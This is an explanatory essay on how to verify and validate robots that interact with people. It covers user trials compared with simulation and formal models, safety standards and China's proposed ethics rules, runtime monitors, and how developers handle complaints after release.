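In the trials, everyone was ready every time. In the simulation, the monitor counted the person as "ready" only if all three sensors reported it. The 53 "not ready" runs match the total of 32 gentle pulls and 21 camera errors counted in the same simulations, so the simulated person was apparently ready in all of them and a sensor missed it. These runs show that the program acts on its sensor readings, but not that the robot keeps hold of an object when the person has no grip on it.

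The formal model had the same weakness. Its simulated person always does the right thing, and the revised version assumes that the sensors never wrongly report that the person is ready. The model required a value for this error rate, and the researchers chose zero, the most favourable one, because no such error had occurred in the trials. But the participants were always ready, so the error could not have occurred, and the researchers acknowledge that the trials could not measure it.

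A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could position the robot's hand over a soft mat, put a foam object in its grip, ask people to look at the object and rest a hand on it without gripping, and count how often the robot lets go.

The monitor's definition of "ready" also explains the difference in the next row. In the simulation, a missed pull counted as the person not being ready. Observers of the trials judged whether the person was ready from what they saw, so a missed pull counted as a failure.

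The paper reports the results for starting speed inconsistently. Its table lists 78 passes and 20 failures in the trials, but its text describes 78 violations. The table is probably right, because the text also calls the violations occasional. If so, the robot started too fast in about a fifth of the trials, and the researchers recommend limiting its speed when it resets. A developer who looked only at successful handovers would have missed this problem.

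The simulations did not test the requirement about speed near a person because the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot. Real people did come that close in the user trials, which tested the requirement 90 times without a failure. However, the measurements came from the robot's own sensing systems. Webster and colleagues recommend independent sensors for real projects, since an error in the robot's measurement of its distance from a person would also affect the test results.

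### The case for combining the methods

Webster and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They chose a simple task so that they could explain every step. They say they measured success only in the "typical use case", in which people know the robot and want the handover to work. They considered ten volunteers enough to demonstrate the method. They also warn that failure rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

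These are good replies to complaints about the sample, but they don't answer the objection that the final agreement was built in. The researchers accept that the trials alone would have produced a similar success rate, but argue that agreement from the other methods gives more confidence in it. It is hard to see why that agreement should add confidence when the trials supplied most of the numbers.

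The disagreements between methods are much more useful. From the gap between 100 and 80 per cent, the researchers learned that nobody had allowed for dropped objects. They then checked the real robot's grip and found that the simulator exaggerated how often it dropped things. When the formal model stayed near 100 per cent with measured errors, they discovered that they had confused errors per reading with errors per handover. Someone using only the formal model would have approved the robot for the factory.

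The researchers acknowledge that finding these mistakes takes extra work. PRISM checked each property in under a minute, and 500 simulations would take less than ten hours on a laptop. Most of the work is probably in building the models, but the paper doesn't report how long that took. Starting with the quicker methods can save some work. In this case, the simulations prompted the researchers to measure the robot's grip before they invited anyone to the laboratory.

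Sometimes the methods will still disagree when time or money runs out. Webster and colleagues suggest using the lowest estimate, so results of 92, 98 and 93 per cent would support a claim of at least 92 per cent. This is sensible if the methods have different weaknesses, but if all three assume a trained and cooperative person, the true rate for everyone else could be lower than even the lowest estimate.

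### Simulations and real people in later handover studies

*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of prediction. Zhang and colleagues compared four methods for deciding how a robot should grip and present an object, first in simulation and then with 30 people. Each person tried each method five times, for 600 trials in total.

The published simulation averages give equal weight to objects that people can take in almost any position and objects, such as screwdrivers, that should arrive handle first. Each participant received two objects of the first kind and three of the second. The middle column shows the simulation results reweighted to match that mix.

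| Method | Simulation | Simulation with the trial mix | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 67.5% | 73.3% |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 49.3% | 60.0% |

The simulation identified the best method, but the one it ranked second came last in trials with people. With the adjusted figures, the simulation's errors range from about 6 to 11 percentage points. Chance could explain some of this error, because 150 trials per method give a margin of error of about eight points either way. Even so, these gaps are a more realistic guide to what an untuned simulator will produce than the 0.2-point gap between BERT2's simulations and trials.

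Zhang and colleagues attribute Contact-Handover's poor result to sensor noise and calibration errors in the real world. The other three methods did better with people than in simulation, perhaps because a real person can reach a little further for a badly placed object, whereas the simulated hand stayed still.

They also found that success rate alone was a poor guide to how people judged a handover. Five separate measures, including safety and whether the robot's fingers blocked where the person wanted to grip, reflected people's opinions better. BERT2's trials used participants' feedback only to help judge whether a handover had worked. None of the eight requirements covers comfort, so we don't know whether people found the 88 successful handovers pleasant or a struggle.

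*Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) addresses the kind of failure that was most common with BERT2. It argues that a robot that waits passively for a pull can't reliably tell a firm grip from an accidental touch. A lower force threshold would catch gentle pulls, but it would also make the robot let go when someone bumps the object.

The robot moves slightly up and down and measures how the person's hand resists. A firm grip resists in both directions, while a hand touching the object from below resists only when the robot moves down. The robot lets go when it calculates with 99 per cent confidence that the person can support half the object's weight and push with half a newton both up and down.

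In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, 97.5 per cent of handovers succeeded, over 30 per cent more than with two common passive methods. The technique targets the cause of seven of BERT2's 12 failures, but the result doesn't show that BERT2 would reach its 95 per cent threshold with it, because the robots, objects and definitions of success differ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a strong sideways push can cause it to give a wrong result.

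### Formal models that learn from people

Other researchers have applied corroborative verification and validation to different machines. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) sketches its use for autonomous vehicles, and *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) combines a formal model of a robot swarm with experiments on real robots. For robots that work closely with people, the model of the person is usually the weakest part.

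In *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021) vary their simulated people more than Webster and colleagues did. Each has a fatigue profile that depends on age and health, so an elderly patient may tire while following a robot along a hospital corridor. The researchers use *statistical model checking*, which estimates the probability of success from a sample of runs instead of exploring every path. They expect the formal model to cover only part of what people do, so they then let real people interact with a simulated robot to look for weaknesses in the results.

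Lestingi (2024), in *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, uses field data to learn a new model of human behaviour, after which the analysis can start again. This automates much of what Webster and colleagues did by hand, but it has the same pitfall. A model learned from one group will fit that group, so developers need to test it on new people to find out whether it predicts how other people behave.

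A robot could also adjust the model while working with a particular person. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) model a dressing robot whose garment may snag. Before use, a model checker produces formulas for risks such as having to abandon the task. During use, the robot updates the probabilities in those formulas from its sensors and the user's comments. If a risk becomes too high, the robot can slow down, use less force or stop.

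The same idea could have helped BERT2. Suppose it starts with the average failure rate of 12 per cent and gives that estimate as much weight as ten handovers. After ten handovers with the participant who had four failures, and ignoring the extra weight that Rafiq and colleagues give to recent events, the new estimate would be:

½ × 12% + ½ × 40% = 26%

For a participant with no failures, it would fall to 6 per cent. The robot could then ask the first person to pull harder and leave the other alone. Rafiq and colleagues tested the robot's basic reactions to snags and discomfort in physical dressing trials. They evaluated the adaptive model mathematically, so it is unclear how well it would work with users.

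User trials are still needed even with stronger proofs. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a safety monitor written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The monitor receives measurements such as distance, speed and force, assigns one of four levels of risk and chooses the mildest response that its safety policy permits. Rashid proves that the monitor never lets the robot continue in a situation it has classed as unsafe. The proof is about the same program that runs, which avoids the risk that a separate model, such as the one in PRISM, leaves out something the real program does.

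However, the proof assumes the measurements are correct and leaves the choice of safety limits to whoever installs the monitor. A proof of this kind would not have covered any of BERT2's 12 failures. Ten happened because sensors misread a cooperative person, and the other two because of a weak grip.

Psychologists and human-factors engineers could help correct such assumptions, but they often can't read the models. Hendry (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in the Design and Verification of Robotic Systems*, points out that existing tools require expertise they can't reasonably be expected to have. Hendry proposes RoboScene, a notation based on diagrams of the messages between person and robot. A psychologist who saw BERT2's model in this notation might well have questioned the assumption that the person is always ready.

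## Official rules and evidence after release

Webster and colleagues based the success rates they required of BERT2 on their own estimates of what a factory or laboratory would accept. A company that sells a robot also has to consider official rules. For robots that aren't medical devices, the main international and European rules rely on the maker's risk assessment, and none requires a trial in which the intended users judge the robot's behaviour.

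### What a maker has to show before sale

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. In the EU, though, a maker who follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that it covers, so many makers treat such standards as the normal route to market. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Applies to | What the maker has to do | Binding? |
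|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Assess and reduce risks, then check the protective measures | No |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | The same, and keep any permitted contact with people within limits | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Nothing yet, because ISO is still writing it | No |
| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU | Assess risks and meet the regulation's health and safety requirements | Yes, from 20 January 2027 |

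None of these includes a list of scenarios to run. Risk assessors have to consider tasks and misuse, which can become scenarios, but a maker can complete the assessment without ever thinking of the dizzy resident.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers robots that fetch things, support someone's movements or carry a person, and ISO's revision extends it to service robots more generally. The hazards in the standard include wrong decisions by the robot and people failing to notice the robot. Makers can check their protective measures by inspection, measurement or practical tests, which may involve a person. Unlike FDA's guidance on medical devices, the standard sets no minimum number of participants from each user group.

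The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the contact limits from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066 (2016). That specification lets a robot press on a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons, or hit it with up to 280 if the hand can move away. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, it treats the body as a spring:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. For a brief blow to the chest, the limit is 280 newtons, the stiffness 25,000 newtons per metre and the body's mass 40 kilograms. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms, and the robot may move at up to:

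280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

A separate limit on pressure came from experiments in which healthy adults reported when increasing pressure began to hurt. These participants never met the robot in question, and a care home resident with brittle ribs could be injured by a robot that stays within the limits. The limits also do not show whether a factory worker would tolerate a harmless bump fifty times a shift.

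Cutting the power to a humanoid robot can make it fall on someone, because it needs power to balance. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover robots that have to balance. Until ISO finishes it, makers have to rely on their own risk assessments and the parts of existing standards that fit.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will replace a directive from 2006, requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as leaning on a guide robot. Where people work near a machine, makers also have to consider the psychological stress it may cause, and some machines that learn have to communicate their planned actions in a way people can understand. Makers would probably need to ask people whether a machine causes them stress or whether they understand what it plans to do, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a user trial. For most machines, the maker does the assessment alone. An outside body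 has to take part in certain cases, including when a self-learning system performs a safety function.

Research also focuses mostly on physical harm. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less work on standards, cybersecurity and social questions.

### China's plan for an ethics standard

China is considering product rules that deal directly with users' feelings. On 2 December 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design. MIIT's short notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites objections to the projects from 3 to 9 December. The ethics document is a proposal to write a standard, though some news reports call it a draft standard. Nobody has to comply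 yet, and the wording could change a lot.

The notice itself leaves the details to an attachment. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list what the standard would require. A humanoid would have to:

- keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on
- get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact
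- have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode
- avoid inducing users to depend on it emotionally
- carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

The robot would also have to protect data automatically in private settings, and the standard would require a scrapped robot's data to be irreversibly destroyed. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, writes that the code is meant to let investigators trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard.

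China's science ministry had issued separate guidelines for robot research two days earlier. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), the guidelines call for visible markers that identify a robot and for ways to suspend or stop it. They also call for developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities to prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

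Some demands in the proposed standard are much easier to test than others. An inspector can check a code in a minute, but finding out whether a robot makes people dependent could take months and require a comparison group. Some demands could also conflict with users' needs. A robot that waits for confirmation before it touches someone can't catch a person who is falling. Constant reminders that it is a robot might reassure one resident with dementia and upset another.

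### How to test an emotional off switch

Testers would have to define "emotional mode" before they could test the switch, even though it looks like the simplest demand. In a robot that talks through a language model, warmth may be spread through everything it says, with no separate part to turn off. One workable definition is that the robot is in emotional mode when it claims feelings of its own, uses endearments, starts affectionate gestures or asks the user to spend more time with it.

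A test could then go like this:

1. A participant uses the robot for a week with the mode on, so that it has shared experiences to refer to.
2. In the middle of a conversation, the participant presses the control. Within two seconds the robot must stop any emotional speech and safely end any affectionate gesture.
3. The participant mentions being lonely and asks whether the robot missed them. It may offer to ring a friend, but it may not claim to have missed anyone.
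4. A tester restarts the robot and installs an update. The mode must stay off.
5. The participant pretends to have chest pain. The robot must still call for help.

The two-second limit and the week are examples. Raters who don't know the setting would count emotional remarks in transcripts from before and after the press. They need both sets of transcripts because otherwise a robot that never made emotional remarks would pass even if the switch did nothing.

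These steps check the mechanism. A user trial would also have to show that residents can find the control some time after someone has explained it, and that the robot doesn't talk them out of pressing it. The trial should include people who have grown fond of the robot, since a companion that stops acting warmly within two seconds could distress them even though it meets the requirement.

### Monitors that keep running

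Developers can keep checking a robot after its release. Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring both a system's requirements and the assumptions behind it, because an assumption can fail before anyone is harmed. For example, a robot whose stopping distance depends on people approaching at no more than 1.6 metres per second could record every faster approach, even when nobody touches it. A hundred such records in a month would be a good reason to increase the distance.

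An alert is useful only if somebody has decided how to respond to it, such as by slowing the robot or withdrawing an update. Krentsel and colleagues also warn that monitors built from the same documents as the program can miss whatever those documents omit, and therefore advise operators to add independent measurements.

An *enforcer* also changes what the robot does. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built one that applies SLEEC rules (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). Their example is a humanoid that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. The enforcer collects facts such as whether the patient is exercising, works out which actions the rules require and sends these to the robot, which puts them ahead of its other tasks. The rules are separate from the robot's program, so people can change a rule without rewriting the program.

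The researchers wrote nine rules and tested the enforcer on 750 random combinations of conditions. A small TurtleBot supplied simulated observations and exchanged messages over Wi-Fi with a workstation running the enforcer. The enforcer selected the expected action every time, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 12 centimetres in the average delay, which would matter for avoiding a collision but not for calling a nurse.

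In 5,500 further tests with artificial rules, the time needed to evaluate a set of rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so twice as many clauses took about four times as long. This is unlikely to be a problem soon, since a set about as large as the biggest published one considered, with 39 rules, took 15 milliseconds.

There was much less evidence from a real humanoid. The researchers demonstrated one rule on a robot called ARI, whose software did not yet support time limits. Four academics, who had all published on SLEEC rules, reviewed the rules, and no patients or nurses took part.

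### When the enforcer follows a bad rule

The researchers derived the expected actions from the same rules that the enforcer applies, so the perfect score shows that the enforcer followed the rules but not that the rules are good. One of the rules seems to have a serious gap.

During training, if the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. Exceptions tell it to encourage a patient who has done too few repetitions, to ask what the patient wants if it has already encouraged them, and to suspend the session and alert a nurse if the exercises have caused a physical problem. But the software considers each exception only when the conditions of all the earlier ones hold. For a patient who has stopped and has a physical problem, the results are:

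| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | shows the next exercise after a minute |
| no | yes | shows the next exercise after a minute |
| yes | no | encourages the patient |
| yes | yes | suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

The nurse hears about the problem in only one case out of four. The random tests very probably included the other three cases and counted them as correct.

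De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately. They argue that encouraging people first avoids unnecessary interruptions and helps the robot distinguish low motivation from a physical problem, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. This order makes sense when a patient sits down without explanation, but much less sense when the robot already has information that the exercise has hurt someone.

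### Working a complaint through the loop

In ordinary development, programmers revise a program until it passes its tests. Krentsel and colleagues add an outer *assurance-revision loop* with five steps, in which evidence from use can also change the requirements, the assumptions about the world and the tests. Such evidence might be a patient's complaint that her knee gave way after six squats out of ten and that the robot urged her to carry on when she told it.

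The developers save the robot's record of the session as evidence. It includes the software version, the rules in force and the conditions the robot detected. They also write down the patient's account, because the record won't show that she felt bullied.

**Find out what has to change.** The same complaint could have several causes:

| What the record shows | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The robot registered the problem and encouraged her, as the rule required | Requirement gap | Change the rule and test the new one |
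| The robot missed the problem, because developers had assumed that patients would report pain on its tablet | Model gap | Correct the assumption, listen for spoken complaints and test with them |
| The rule required a nurse, but the program didn't call one | Program error that the tests missed | Fix the program and add the missing test |

**Revise the rule and the tests.** Say the record shows the requirement gap. The developers write a new rule:

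*When exercise causes a physical problem, suspend the session, tell the user and alert the nurse.*

Adding this rule also requires limiting the old one to patients without a physical problem. The enforcer applies all its rules together, so otherwise the robot would still encourage her while it called the nurse. Another of the nine rules, which makes the robot encourage patients who complain of tiredness while exercising, needs the same exception. Patients and nurses also have to agree on what counts as a physical problem, or sessions will end over ordinary muscle aches.

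Testers also turn the complaint into a scenario in which a patient stops partway through an exercise and reports pain. They can vary the number of repetitions completed, whether the robot has already encouraged the patient, and whether the patient speaks, uses the tablet or only clutches a knee. In one run, a healthy performer stops after six of ten squats, before any encouragement, and says that their knee hurts. The robot passes if it alerts the nurse within five seconds and doesn't urge the performer to continue. In a matching run, the performer says only that they are tired, and the robot should not call anyone.

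Every test needs to be run again. Some old tests will now fail because they require encouragement from the robot. For each failure, someone has to decide whether the new result is what people wanted or a new mistake.

The developers should release the change gradually. They can replay recorded sessions to estimate how often the new rule would call a nurse, then run it alongside the old rule without letting it make calls, then use it on one ward. They should decide beforehand what would make them stop, such as more than two unnecessary calls a day, and check that they can restore the old version.

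Krentsel and colleagues also suggest recording each lesson with its evidence, its owner, the situations it applies to and the conditions for reviewing it. Otherwise, a rule added after one knee injury may still make the robot interrupt patients years later, when nobody remembers why the rule was added.

The loop was designed for software, where restoring an earlier version often undoes most of the damage. Restoring a robot's earlier software can't undo an injury the robot has caused, such as a broken hip. Robot developers therefore need stronger evidence before they start the gradual release, especially for changes that affect movement or contact.

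### Complaints, incidents and updates

Robots can automatically record collisions, emergency stops and broken rules, but they can't reliably record fear or humiliation, so developers also need people to report problems. The EU regulation partly addresses this by requiring makers, where the risks justify it, to investigate complaints and, if necessary, keep a register of them.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people had a problem. Suppose a care home's robots make 6,000 corridor trips in a month and 12 people complain of being frightened, or one complaint per 500 trips. If only one frightened person in ten complains, the robots actually frightened one person per 50 trips. Residents who can't speak easily will complain least, and a visitor may not know whom to tell. Staff could reach some of the people who never complain by asking a few residents each week about their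 latest encounter with the robot. An identifying code like the one in China's proposal would help visitors only if they could read it and it led to someone who answers.

Updates weaken the evidence gathered so far. If a robot has handed over 3,000 objects without dropping one, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about one in 1,000. Those handovers are weak evidence about a new version with a different grip controller. If the update changes only the colour of a light, the old evidence about gripping probably still holds, although the new colour can confuse people about what the robot will do. Developers should therefore repeat every test that the change could affect, plus a fixed set of the most safety-critical ones in case they have misjudged what it affects. Under the EU regulation, anyone who makes certain unplanned changes, including software changes, that create or increase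 a risk takes on the maker's duties.

### A delivery robot in the way

Robots can cause problems for people who never chose to use them. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood, California, showed a Serve Robotics delivery robot cutting in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stopping in his way. The man objected publicly.

The video doesn't show what Serve had tested, or whether the fault was in a requirement, an assumption or the program. Several of the earlier steps could have exposed the problem. Scooter users would probably have mentioned blocked pavements in an interview, and a list of situations that combined types of pavement user with narrow places would have included a scooter. But a monitor that counts only collisions could have passed a robot that stops and blocks the way.

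Hazard analysis looks like the best chance, because it makes developers question the robot's safest-looking action. Stopping is a sensible response to uncertainty when the person nearby can walk round the robot. If analysts applied a guide word to the condition "the person can continue along the pavement", they would ask who can't, and would find that someone on a scooter can't step off the kerb to get past. Testers could then have a robot overtake a scooter and stop at various points. They could fail any run in which the robot leaves the scooter too little room to pass.

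### Whether release makes users into test subjects

Critics can reasonably object that a company that learns from complaints is experimenting on its customers. People in a trial give informed consent and can leave, and an ethics committee reviews the risks. The man on the scooter, who wasn't a customer, had none of these protections.

Developers can reply that some needs appear only in use. Krentsel and colleagues make this point about software, and the change in people's priorities after they received a robot arm is some evidence that it also applies to robots. Delaying release also means that someone who could use a robot arm to drink without help has to manage without the arm in the meantime.

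The reply is convincing for needs that developers could not have found in another way. Nobody can reliably predict how many reminders a person will want after living with a robot for three months, and a wrong guess mostly causes irritation. The reply fails for the blocked scooter, because people who use wheelchairs and scooters already had to deal with obstructed pavements before delivery robots existed, and a developer could have asked them.

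Releasing only a few robots at first prevents most of the harm from a rare fault, but may well not reveal the fault. Suppose a fault injures someone once in 10,000 trips, and each robot makes 20 trips a day. A company that starts with a thousand robots should expect 60 injuries in the first month. With ten robots it should expect 0.6, and there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one injury that would reveal the fault. A first month without injuries therefore isn't enough to justify releasing the other 990 robots at once.

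Even a small release exposes people to robots they haven't agreed to. A care home can ask its residents before a robot arrives, let them keep it out of their rooms and give them a quick way to stop it. On a public pavement, nobody can ask every passer-by, so the company should have to fix more of the foreseeable problems before release, and the city should be able to remove the robots if passers-by object.
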